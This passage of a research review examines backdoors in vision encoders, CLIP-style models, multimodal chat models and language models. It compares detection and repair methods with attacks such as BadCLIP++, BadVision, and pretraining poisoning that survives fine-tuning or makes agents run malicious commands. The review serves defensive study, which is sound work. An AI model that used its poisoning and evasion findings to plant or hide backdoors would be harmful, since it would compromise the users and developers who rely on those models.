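DECREE did much worse here than in its own paper, where it flagged none of the 12 clean CLIP encoders. It did worst against BadCLIP, which is newer than DECREE. Lie Detector's figures are better throughout, but its designers measured them on only ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack. Figures such as 97.5% must be averages over repeated runs. A scanner that flags none of ten clean models could still have a long-run false alarm rate of 25%.

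Few customers can afford to train a large encoder twice. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues compare the suspect encoder with trusted public encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. They train a small network on clean images to judge whether the suspect encoder's embedding of an image fits the public encoders' embeddings of it. For a stop sign with the attacker's sticker, the suspect encoder's embedding would resemble that of a speed-limit sign, while the public encoders' embeddings would still resemble those of a stop sign.

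The ideal version of this network provably separates matching from mismatched embeddings by an average margin at least as large as the mutual information between the suspect encoder's embeddings and the trusted ones. In the theorem, a mismatched embedding comes from another random image, which only roughly models a backdoor. The method also scores one image at a time, so it can't reveal that the encoder is backdoored until a triggered image arrives.

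Both comparisons are less useful if the encoders share a backdoor. This could happen if their developers trained them on the same poisoned web data.

### What to do about a doubtful score

Suppose the traffic-sign company scans its encoder and DECREE returns 0.09. If backdoors are as rare as one in 1,000, the encoder is probably clean, but the company may not want to rely on that. The simplest response is to use a different encoder, if another one is good enough.

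A second scan can help if it works differently from the first. If its error rates were the same as DECREE's and its mistakes were independent, a second alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor from 5% to about 75%. In practice, the mistakes are probably not independent, because a clean encoder that is unusually sensitive to small patterns could cause false alarms in both scans.

The company can also paste the recovered pattern onto its own photographs. If its classifier then labels most of them "speed limit", the company has a problem, whether an attacker planted the pattern or the encoder learned it by accident.

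Another option is to remove any backdoor without deciding whether there is one. Saha and colleagues did this with distillation, training a new encoder (the student) to imitate the suspect one (the teacher) on clean images. For each image, they calculated how similar the teacher's embedding was to its embeddings of a random set of other images, then trained the student to reproduce those similarities. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student has little opportunity to learn the teacher's response to it.

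Distillation works against backdoors for the same reason that clean accuracy reveals so little about them: on clean images, a backdoored encoder produces nearly the same outputs as a clean one. If the outputs were identical, a student trained on them would learn the same thing from either encoder and end up without the backdoor. Because they match only approximately, a trace of the backdoor could remain in the student.

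Saha and colleagues tested distillation on encoders from their attack with 1% poisoned data:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | False positives without the trigger | False positives with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 50.1% | 26 | 1,683 |
| Distilled on 25% of the dataset | 44.6% | 35 | 38 |
| Distilled on 10% | 38.3% | 41 | 45 |
| Distilled on 5% | 32.1% | 41 | 54 |

After distillation on a quarter of the dataset, about 32,000 images, the trigger added only about three false positives. Distillation also lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points, and this loss grew quickly with less data. A company that distilled every flagged encoder would presumably see a similar drop in the clean ones, which make up 95% of the alarms in the one-in-1,000 example.

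Repairs that use the recovered pattern can reduce clean accuracy less. SSL-Cleanse retrains the encoder to give an image similar embeddings with and without the pattern. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100 encoders trained with MoCo v2, this reduced the patch attack's success rate from 35.1% to 0.2% and clean accuracy from 61.6% to 60.1%. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned their models on correctly labelled images that contained the recovered pattern. This reduced average attack success from 84.4% to 6.1% and hardly changed clean accuracy.

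These repairs depend on finding roughly the right pattern, and they may not carry over to other attacks. On GhostEncoder, for example, SSL-Cleanse's repair ruined clean accuracy even when it used the true triggers. Distillation doesn't require finding a pattern, but it does require trigger-free images. If the company collects them from the same websites as the poisoned pretraining data, the student could learn the backdoor from its teacher.

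## What can be measured on the training data and on incoming images?

Ordinary test photographs don't contain the trigger, but a poisoned training set contains many copies of it, often hundreds. To use the backdoor, an attacker also has to get an image with the trigger to the finished classifier. A trainer can therefore search the data and remove poisoned images before training the final encoder, and a user can check each photograph as it arrives.

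An attacker who tampers with the encoder directly can leave the training data unchanged, so searching the data won't reveal the attack. Checking incoming images can work against both encoder tampering and data poisoning, but only once someone submits an image containing the trigger.

### Searching for patches that regroup other images

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, designed a method called PatchSearch for the patch attack of Saha and colleagues. The trainer first trains an encoder on the suspect data, poison included, and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by embedding. PatchSearch then gives an image a poison score in three steps:

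1. It finds the small square of the image that does most to put the image in its cluster.
2. It pastes this square onto 1,000 other images.
3. It counts how many of them move to the first image's cluster.

A square of dog fur moves few images. A square containing the trigger moves many, because the encoder has learned to respond to it.

To save time, PatchSearch scores a few images from each cluster, drops the clusters with the lowest scores and repeats. On ImageNet-100 it scored about 8,000 of the 127,000 images. On average, at least 96% of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned. PatchSearch uses those 20 to train a classifier that recognises the patch, then runs the classifier on the whole dataset.

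In three experiments, the classifier found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images. At that rate, it would miss at most about 13 of 650 poisoned images, and Saha and colleagues' attack had almost no effect even with 65. For a large encoder trained with MoCo v3, a successor to MoCo v2, removing the flagged images and retraining cut false positives from 1,709 to 40, compared with 27 for a clean encoder. Clean accuracy fell from 70.6% to 70.2%.

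Only 48% to 60% of the flagged images were poisoned. That would be a poor result for a scanner of encoders, but here each false alarm loses the trainer just one image out of 127,000.

However, the number of flagged images doesn't show whether anyone poisoned the data. PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images from a clean dataset, more than the 1,100 to 2,400 it removed from the poisoned ones. Someone would have to look at the top-ranked images to find out.

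PatchSearch needs no trusted data, and even the images it pastes squares onto may be poisoned. But the encoder used for the search must have learned the backdoor. On a small network trained with MoCo v2, the attack was too weak for PatchSearch to detect. Tejankar and colleagues solved this by searching with a larger encoder, which was easier to attack, and then training the small network on the filtered data.

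The method also assumes that the trigger is a small patch, so it isn't suited to CTRL.

### Contrasting suspect images with trusted ones

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, make no assumption about the trigger's shape, but they need a set of images known to be clean. They used 1,000, without labels. ASSET trains a new network with *k* outputs, *g*₁ to *g<sub>k</sub>*, and measures how much the outputs for an image *x* differ from their average:

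$$V(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x) - \bar g(x)\big)^2$$

The training lowers *V* on the trusted images and raises it on the suspect dataset:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \operatorname*{average}_{x \,\in\, \text{trusted}} V(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{average}_{x \,\in\, \text{suspect}} V(x)$$

Clean images in the suspect dataset resemble the trusted ones, so the two effects roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images have no counterpart among the trusted images, so their *V* is high.

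This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because nearly all the images on which it raises *V* are clean. ASSET therefore adds an inner step that uses an encoder trained on the suspect data to pick out the most suspicious images in each batch, and raises *V* only on those.

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR10 with four training methods, against CTRL and two kinds of patch attack. It found between 91% and 98% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.73% of the clean ones. After filtering, CTRL's success rate against SimCLR fell to 2.5%, close to the 1.8% for an encoder trained without poison. The rate before filtering was 81.4% in one of the paper's tables and 61.4% in another. Clean accuracy was 85.3% before filtering and 85.9% after.

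ASSET found most of the patch poison even though those attacks hardly worked, so it seems to depend less than PatchSearch does on the encoder learning the backdoor well. But the patch poison was not rare. The paper gives its rate as 0.5% in some tables and 5% in another, and only 5%, or 2,500 images, fits the results. For example, one competing filter caught 0.08% of the poison, which is two of 2,500 images but less than one of 250.

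If the trusted images also contain the trigger, training both raises and lowers *V* for triggered images, which should weaken the contrast. Suppose a trainer draws 1,000 "trusted" images at random from the suspect dataset. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, there is a 90% chance that none contains the trigger. At 0.5%, about five would. A person can inspect 1,000 images by eye, but would probably miss a pattern as faint as CTRL's.

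### Looking for images without close neighbours

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents a detection method that requires neither trusted images nor a guess about the trigger's shape. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on poisoned copies of the 2.3 million image-text pairs they could still download from Conceptual Captions. In the resulting embeddings, poisoned images lay close to one another and far from everything else.

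Such a tight group is easy to find when poison is rare. In a random batch of 2,048 pairs with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image shares the batch with only 0.2 other poisoned images on average. Nearly all its nearest neighbours are clean images, and they are a long way off. Let *d<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) be the distance from image *q* to its *k*th nearest neighbour. One of the scores Huang and colleagues used compares this distance with the same distance for each of the *k* neighbours:

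$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \,\in\, \text{neighbours of } q} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A score near one means that the image's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. A score of three means that the image is roughly three times as far from its *k*th neighbour as its neighbours are from theirs.

The signal weakens once a poisoned image has *k* other poisoned images in its batch. With *k* = 16, as in the main experiments, this happens at a poisoning rate of about 16/2,048, or 0.8%. Increasing *k* to 256 raises that rate to 12.5%. Huang and colleagues report that their methods can work at poisoning rates up to 10%.

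The score's AUC was at least 0.97 for all ten attacks tested with one network design. With a vision transformer, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. It was lowest for an attack that added the trigger only to images whose captions already mentioned the target, and left the captions unchanged. That attack succeeded only 19% of the time, so the model may not have learned the trigger well enough for the poisoned images to stand out.

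To test the filter, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest scores on a refined version of this measure and retrained the model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Across the nine attacks tested, the highest remaining success rate was 15%, for three triggers with different targets. For the patch attack, the filter removed about 230,000 images to catch about 230 poisoned ones, but clean accuracy fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Many of the outliers were useless anyway, such as placeholders for pictures that no longer exist. Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four GPUs, not counting the time to train the first model.

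The filter also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. Similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, had the same effect as poisoned data. They were among the strongest outliers in the original dataset and appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the data. Huang and colleagues used trigger inversion to recover a pattern that made their own model match 92% of ImageNet test images to the cake caption. They found another such pattern, with a 99% success rate, in a publicly released model trained on a related, larger dataset.

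*DEFUSE* (Chen et al.) tested several filters on datasets in which 1% of the images were poisoned, letting each filter remove up to 10% of the images. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images caught, then the attack's success rate after retraining.

| Filter | Patch attack, image-only encoder | Patch attack, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 51.2% | – / 95.2% |
| Density | 8.5% / 70.9% | 93.8% / 2.1% |
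| PatchSearch scores alone | 23.1% / 58.1% | 11.5% / 87.0% |
| PatchSearch with a patch classifier | 98.3% / 0.9% | 26.9% / 93.0% |

The density filter worked for CLIP but did no better than random removal for the image-only encoder. Entanglement probably explains the difference. In the attack on CLIP, the poisoned pictures can show anything, and only their captions connect them to the target. In the image-only attack, they are pictures of the target class and lie among its clean images. PatchSearch worked for the image-only encoder but not for CLIP. Most of its success came from the final classifier, which in this test also learned from 10,000 clean images.

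### Do other encoders agree about an incoming image?

A user who can't filter the training data can still compare the encoder's output for each image with the outputs of trusted public encoders, as Chen and colleagues do in *The Platonic Defense*. The method treats disagreement as a warning sign because, under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, large encoders trained separately end up representing the same images as similar. Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement among most of the eight trained models they compared, and almost none among untrained networks of the same designs.

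To make the embeddings comparable, the defence trains a network that takes the suspect encoder's embedding of an image and the embeddings from *K* reference encoders, and converts them to lists *h* and *h*₁ to *h<sub>K</sub>* of equal length. The energy score is

$$E = -\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h, h_k) - \beta$$

where α, which is positive, and β are constants that the network learns. The energy is low when the embeddings fit together and high when they don't. For every clean image, the network trains on the true combination of embeddings and on four false ones, in which some embeddings come from other images. It learns to give the true combination the lowest energy, without any labels or triggered images.

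The user then flags photographs whose energy exceeds a threshold. This requires only the suspect encoder's embeddings, so it also works with an encoder accessed through an online service.

### What the guarantee covers

The margin guarantee mentioned in the previous section applies to an ideal energy. Let *S* be the suspect encoder's embedding of a random image and *R* the reference embeddings. The ideal energy is

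$$E^*(s, r) = -\log p(s \mid r) + \psi(r)$$

so it is high when the suspect embedding *s* is improbable given the reference embeddings *r*. The term ψ can be any function of the reference embeddings alone.

Now compare the average energy when *S* and *R* come from the same image (matched) with the average when they come from two unrelated images (mismatched). The ψ terms cancel because *R* has the same distribution in both cases. The matched average of the remaining term is the conditional entropy *H*(*S*|*R*), the uncertainty about *S* that remains once *R* is known. The mismatched average is *H*(*S*), the uncertainty without knowing *R*, plus a divergence *D* that is never negative. The gap is therefore

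$$\text{mismatched} - \text{matched} = H(S) - H(S \mid R) + D = I(S;R) + D \;\ge\; I(S;R)$$

*I*(*S*;*R*) is the mutual information, which measures how much information the reference embeddings give about the suspect embeddings. If the two were independent, it would be zero and no gap would be guaranteed. The more information they share on ordinary images, the larger the guaranteed gap.

A gap between averages doesn't settle what happens for a single image, so Chen and colleagues also bound the error rates. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the share of errors of either kind is at most

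$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

where γ is the gap and κ describes how widely the scores scatter around their averages. If γ is six times κ, for example, each error rate is at most 1.1%. The paper notes that for scores confined to a fixed range, half the width of the range always works as κ. But the gap can't exceed the width of the range, which is then 2κ, so this version of the bound never falls below 61%. A useful guarantee requires evidence that the scores scatter much less than their range allows.

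The guarantee depends on three further assumptions: the trained network comes close to the ideal energy, the reference encoders are clean, and triggered images behave like random mismatches. Chen and colleagues only conjecture a version of the last one. A random mismatch might pair the embedding of a boat with reference embeddings of a stop sign. The attacker's sticker pairs the embedding of a speed-limit sign with reference embeddings of a stop sign, and the encoders may disagree less than in a random mismatch because both are traffic signs.

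### Detection, repair and poisoned references

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet, with seven attacks on an image-only encoder and two on CLIP. These are the average AUCs:

| Detector | Image-only encoder | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic defence | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Decomp (an earlier method designed for CLIP) | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Beatrix | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| DeDe | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Density | 0.31 | 1.00 |

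The Platonic defence was the only detector that did well in both columns, though it was not the best in either. Its weakest result on a single attack was 0.84.

The density method's 0.31 is well below chance, so on average triggered images had closer neighbours than clean ones did. This is also a signal, but in the opposite direction from the one Huang and colleagues found, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which direction to look for.

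The defence can also repair embeddings. A second network learns to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's clean embeddings, using the reference embeddings. For an incoming image, it generates an embedding that fits the references. On the image-only encoder, the repair cut average attack success from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Clean accuracy rose from about 75.6% to 77.5%.

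The rise in clean accuracy probably comes from the public reference encoders, since the repaired embedding contains information from them. But a user who trusts those encoders could build the classifier on them and discard the suspect one. The defence makes most sense when the suspect encoder does something the public ones can't, but they may then provide less information about its embeddings.

Chen and colleagues also tested repair with some or all of its four reference encoders compromised. With all four clean, the attack never succeeded. Which reference they compromised mattered more than how many. When SigLIP2, a public image-text encoder, was clean, attack success always stayed below 4%, even with the other three compromised. Compromising SigLIP2 alone raised attack success to 25.7%, and compromising all four raised it to 100%.

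In the same test, accuracy on clean images fell to 32.7% when only SigLIP2 was compromised and to zero when all four encoders were. A backdoor that several encoders had learned from the same poisoned web data would normally leave clean accuracy intact, so the test may be a poor model of that case. With such a backdoor, the encoders' outputs for a triggered image would agree and the energy would stay low.

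### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

Another way to check an embedding is to turn it back into a picture. If the embedding of a stop sign with a sticker yields a picture of a speed-limit sign, something is wrong.

According to Chen and colleagues, DeDe (2025) trains a decoder on clean images to fill in a hidden part of each image, using the visible part and the suspect encoder's embedding. To test an image, it hides part of it and compares the decoder's reconstruction with the hidden pixels. A large difference suggests that the embedding doesn't match the image.

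DeDe can miss a trigger when the visible part of an image contains enough information for the decoder to reproduce the whole image despite a misleading embedding. In *DEFUSE*, Chen and colleagues found this with a trigger 4 pixels wide on images of traffic signs 32 pixels wide. DeDe's AUC dropped to 0.82, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. They attribute DeDe's poor results in their main tests to larger images, which were 224 pixels wide, compared with 64 in DeDe's own paper. DeDe competes with their own method, which could bias their tests, but *FIDA* reports similar weaknesses.

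DEFUSE gives its decoder no part of the original image. It starts with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that normally works from text, and fine-tunes it to generate pictures from the suspect encoder's embeddings. An embedding doesn't contain enough detail to reproduce every pixel, so DEFUSE compares content instead. If *f* is the suspect encoder, *G* the generator and φ a trusted reference encoder such as DINOv2, the score for an image *x* is

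$$s(x) = \cos\big(\varphi(x),\, \varphi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

and a low score suggests a trigger. For an attack on CLIP, this score had an AUC of 0.997, while comparing pixels gave 0.735.

Across seven attacks, DEFUSE caught 76% to 98% of triggered images, and 77% to 92% of its alarms were correct. The test sets seem to have contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images. If so, the results for the patch attack (85% caught, 81% of alarms correct) imply that DEFUSE also flagged about 20% of the clean images, which is too many for a traffic-sign system to reject. At that rate, if one incoming image in 1,000 had the trigger, there would be more than 200 false alarms for each correct one.

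Chen and colleagues found that reconstructions of clean images matched the originals best when the picture showed one clear object, and worst when the scene was crowded or ambiguous. A user whose photographs are mostly of busy streets will probably get more false alarms.

DEFUSE can also filter training data. In the test with 1% poison, it caught 92.6% of the poison for CLIP and disabled the attack. For the image-only encoder, it caught 43.8% of the patch poison, but attack success fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%. Removing nearly half of the poison therefore doesn't always weaken an attack much, though Saha and colleagues' results at different poisoning rates might suggest that it would. With the same kind of extra classifier as PatchSearch, DEFUSE caught over 99% of the poison in both datasets.

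DEFUSE assumes that the generator, the images used to fine-tune it and the reference encoder are all clean. Chen and colleagues tested poison only in the fine-tuning images. Up to 30,000 poisoned images, about 3% of the total, had little effect, perhaps because the generator had already learned what ordinary pictures look like in its earlier training. It would be more serious if the reference encoder had the same backdoor. The generated picture would show a speed-limit sign, and the reference encoder would also give the original photograph, sticker included, a speed-limit embedding, so the two embeddings would match and DEFUSE would accept the image.

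An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can also alter a triggered image slightly to raise its score. In a test on 50 images, this lowered the AUC to 0.78, and adding random noise to the images brought it back to 0.90.

The table lists what each method measures and where it is known, or can be expected, to fail.

| Method | Object inspected | Signal | Access needed | Clean resource it trusts | Failure |
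|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | Training images | A small square moves other images into its cluster | Training data and an encoder trained on it | None | Triggers that aren't small patches; weakly learned backdoors |
| ASSET | Training images | Outputs vary widely after training against trusted images | Training data and an encoder trained on it | About 1,000 unlabelled images | Poison among the trusted images should weaken the contrast |
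| Density | Training images with captions | Nearest neighbours are unusually far away | Training data and a model trained on it | None | Image-only encoders |
| Platonic defence | Incoming images | Suspect and reference encoders disagree | Embeddings | Reference encoders and clean images | Compromised references, especially SigLIP2 |
| DeDe | Incoming images | Rebuilt pixels differ from the original | Embeddings | Clean images for the decoder | Small triggers; larger images |
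| DEFUSE | Incoming or training images | Rebuilt picture shows different content | Embeddings | Image generator, reference encoder and mostly clean images | Many false alarms; a backdoor shared with the reference encoder |

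## Does the argument hold for image-text models and language models?

The argument about clean accuracy also applies to image-text models and chatbots, because their ordinary benchmarks, like ordinary photographs of traffic signs, don't contain an attacker's trigger. The kind of pretraining changes how a trigger becomes tied to its target and how much poisoned data that takes.

### Captions do the work of labels

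Image-only pretraining has no labels to connect a trigger to its target, but image-text pretraining has captions, which usually come from whoever supplies the picture. If a photograph of a boat has a patch on it and a caption about bananas, the model can lower its loss by giving the patch an embedding like that of the word "banana".

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to test this. They trained CLIP-style models on the 3 million image-text pairs of Conceptual Captions. Their easier attack used no trigger and aimed only to get one picture misclassified as a chosen class. With three poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded in 40% of attempts against a zero-shot classifier with 1,000 classes. On a dataset five times as large, it succeeded 20% of the time with 15 poisoned pairs.

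A backdoor that works on any picture required more poisoned data. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Saha and colleagues' image-only attack had almost no effect at five times that rate. None of the models Carlini and Terzis poisoned had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy.

Measuring attack success was expensive, because they trained 32 models for each poisoning rate. For further experiments they used a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score, which compares embeddings instead of counting predictions:

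$$z = \frac{\text{average similarity of two triggered images} - \text{average similarity of two ordinary images}}{\sigma}$$

σ is the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary images. The paper's formula divides by the variance, but its reported values fit the standard deviation. In one backdoored model, the average similarity between two triggered images was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary ones, which gives a z-score of about 5. DECREE later relied on the same high similarity between triggered images. Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate the z-score, so it helps researchers more than users.

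With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score hardly changed as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, it stayed about the same until the dataset reached a million pairs, then fell. The number of poisoned pairs therefore seems to matter more than their share of the data, as long as there are enough of them. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, but it worked every time on one with 30 million.

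### One encoder, two attack success rates

Carlini and Terzis noticed that a zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when a linear probe on the same encoder was not. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, found that the gap can be enormous. They applied 13 attacks to a released CLIP model, with "banana" as the target class. These are some of their results on ImageNet:

| Attack | Clean accuracy, zero-shot | Attack success, zero-shot | Clean accuracy, linear probe | Attack success, linear probe |
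|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | – | 65.2% | – |
| BadNets (patch) | 58.7% | 97.0% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| BadEncoder | 58.6% | 89.0% | 64.6% | 1.4% |
| mmPoison | 58.7% | 2.9% | 64.6% | 0.1% |
| VLTrojan | 54.6% | 2.7% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 58.6% | 98.8% | 64.6% | 76.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 58.9% | 99.99% | 64.4% | 87.4% |

Twelve of the 13 backdoored models had a zero-shot accuracy between 58.4% and 58.9%, while attack success ranged from 3% to almost 100%, so clean accuracy did not indicate which backdoors worked. The only model with a conspicuous drop in accuracy, VLTrojan's, had the weakest backdoor.

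A user who still had the original CLIP could detect a one-point drop, but harmless training can lower accuracy by more. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the clean model on clean data, its accuracy fell to 55.4%.

The gap probably arises because the poisoned captions tie the trigger to the text "banana", which the zero-shot classifier uses. A linear probe learns from labelled photographs of bananas instead, and the embeddings of triggered images may not be close to the embeddings of those photographs. A tester who tries a suspected trigger on only one kind of classifier could wrongly conclude that the encoder is safe.

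BadCLIP++ also survives further training better than older attacks. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the zero-shot success of BadNets from 97.0% to 64.5%, but left BadCLIP++ at 99.99%. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 99.9% under all 19 defences, but its results include a rate of 96.3% after a defence called CleanerCLIP.

### Triggers in the text

An attacker can also put the trigger in the text. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned captions so that adding a certain word or sentence to any description makes the model treat it as describing the target class. Ordinary image searches still return the right pictures, but when the query contained the trigger, the top result was what the attacker wanted up to 98.7% of the time.

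The pictures in the library are unaltered, so scanning the image encoder or filtering incoming images would miss the attack. Yao and colleagues also note that text usually stays intact as it spreads online, while compression and cropping can damage a trigger in an image. Three defences designed for CLIP failed to stop the attack.

### Encoders inside chat models

Many chat models that accept pictures combine a pretrained image encoder with a language model. LLaVA, for example, uses an image encoder from CLIP and keeps it frozen, so a backdoor in that encoder would also have been present in the chat model.

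*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents a tampering attack of this kind called BadVision. The encoder gives any triggered image a representation similar to that of a picture the attacker chose. The chat model then describes that picture and answers further questions about it. The target is a picture instead of a class, and the false answers have no fixed wording that a defender could search for.

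With the tampered encoder, LLaVA described the attacker's picture for 100% of triggered images from five datasets. A second chat model, MiniGPT-4, did so for 98% to 99%. LLaVA's scores on eight ordinary benchmarks fell by an average of only 1.4 points. The backdoor also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further changes.

Ordinary benchmarks exposed a cruder attack. When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to LLaVA's encoder, the chat model's clean scores collapsed, and the attack succeeded only about 2% of the time. On clean images, the tampered encoder's embeddings had an average similarity of about 0.55 to the original encoder's, compared with 0.95 for BadVision. A chat model uses far more of the encoder's output than a classifier does, sometimes over 40,000 numbers instead of about 500, so careless tampering can do more damage.

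BadEncoder worked well on MiniGPT-4's encoder, but DECREE detected it there. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1, and it missed BadVision in both encoders, which scored 0.22 and 0.50. BadVision was designed to evade this kind of search and was tested only on chat models from 2023.

### A few hundred documents in a language model

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their users read what the model writes instead of training a classifier on its embeddings. The closest equivalents of clean accuracy are benchmark scores and the quality of the model's text when the prompt has no trigger. One measure of that quality is perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens,

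$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, while gibberish has high perplexity.

The largest study of poisoned pretraining is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers planted a harmless backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining.

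They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They trained each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each version three times, which makes 72 models.

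The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeably worse text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, while 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, much as Carlini and Terzis found with 300 image-text pairs. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in this study, so it can't fully separate their effects. But the smaller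 models gave similar results when the amount of text varied by a factor of four.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model and planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German when a prompt contains the trigger. They measured how often the model continued in English on prompts without the trigger (clean accuracy) and on prompts with a phrase that resembles the trigger (near-trigger accuracy). Both stayed high, so a tester who typed something close to the trigger would probably see nothing unusual.

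The study tested simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and more complex ones might require more documents. Its largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves and left detection to future work. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, although further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

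### Do these backdoors survive later training?

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers and then train it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, applied both steps to models with up to 7 billion parameters, after poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining data. They tried four attacks:

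| What the attacker wants | Needs a trigger? | Measurable after later training? |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Yes |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a certain product or false fact | No | Yes |

The gibberish attack still worked when the poisoned share was 0.001%, or about a million tokens. This is more than twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so neither paper shows that 250 documents would be enough for the attack to survive later training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' text had perplexity indistinguishable from that of clean models' text, so Zhang and colleagues warn that standard tests might miss the backdoor.

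Safety training seemed to overwrite the backdoor for harmful requests, but the trigger still changed the model's output, often making it incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn this attack properly.

The attack on beliefs has no trigger, so the argument about clean tests doesn't apply to it in the same way. Anyone who asks which of the two printers is better can get the biased answer, but an ordinary benchmark would miss the bias unless it included that question.

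In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended these experiments to agents, which carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained the models as agents using only clean data. This training included a stage of reinforcement learning. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a malicious program whenever the trigger appears.

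The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all later training, the most effective attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts. The models never issued the malicious command on ordinary test prompts. Hu and colleagues conclude that testing a model's capabilities on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor.

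In the 92.7% figure, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)³², so an average success rate of only 8% per attempt could produce this result. That rate may be enough for an attacker with many victims, but a tester who tried the right trigger once could easily see no sign of the backdoor.

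The trigger in this attack was a company's name in a file path. This complicates the earlier calculation of how likely a test is to contain the trigger, because that now depends on whose files the test uses. Such paths could be common on the company's own computers but absent from public benchmarks, so a company that tests agents on copies of its own systems might set off a backdoor aimed at it. A backdoor triggered by a rare string hidden in text that the agent reads succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts.

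Attack success rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Whether this trend continues in much larger models is unknown. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but this result comes from a single training run.

### Poison that does little by itself

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing can fail when a developer trains a model on each source of training data separately and looks for odd behaviour. The experiments covered fine-tuning of two small language models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a tiny classifier of handwritten digits, but not pretraining.

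In the main experiment, a model with instructions to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German, although earlier research had found that such data can pass on a trait when both models start from the same weights. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

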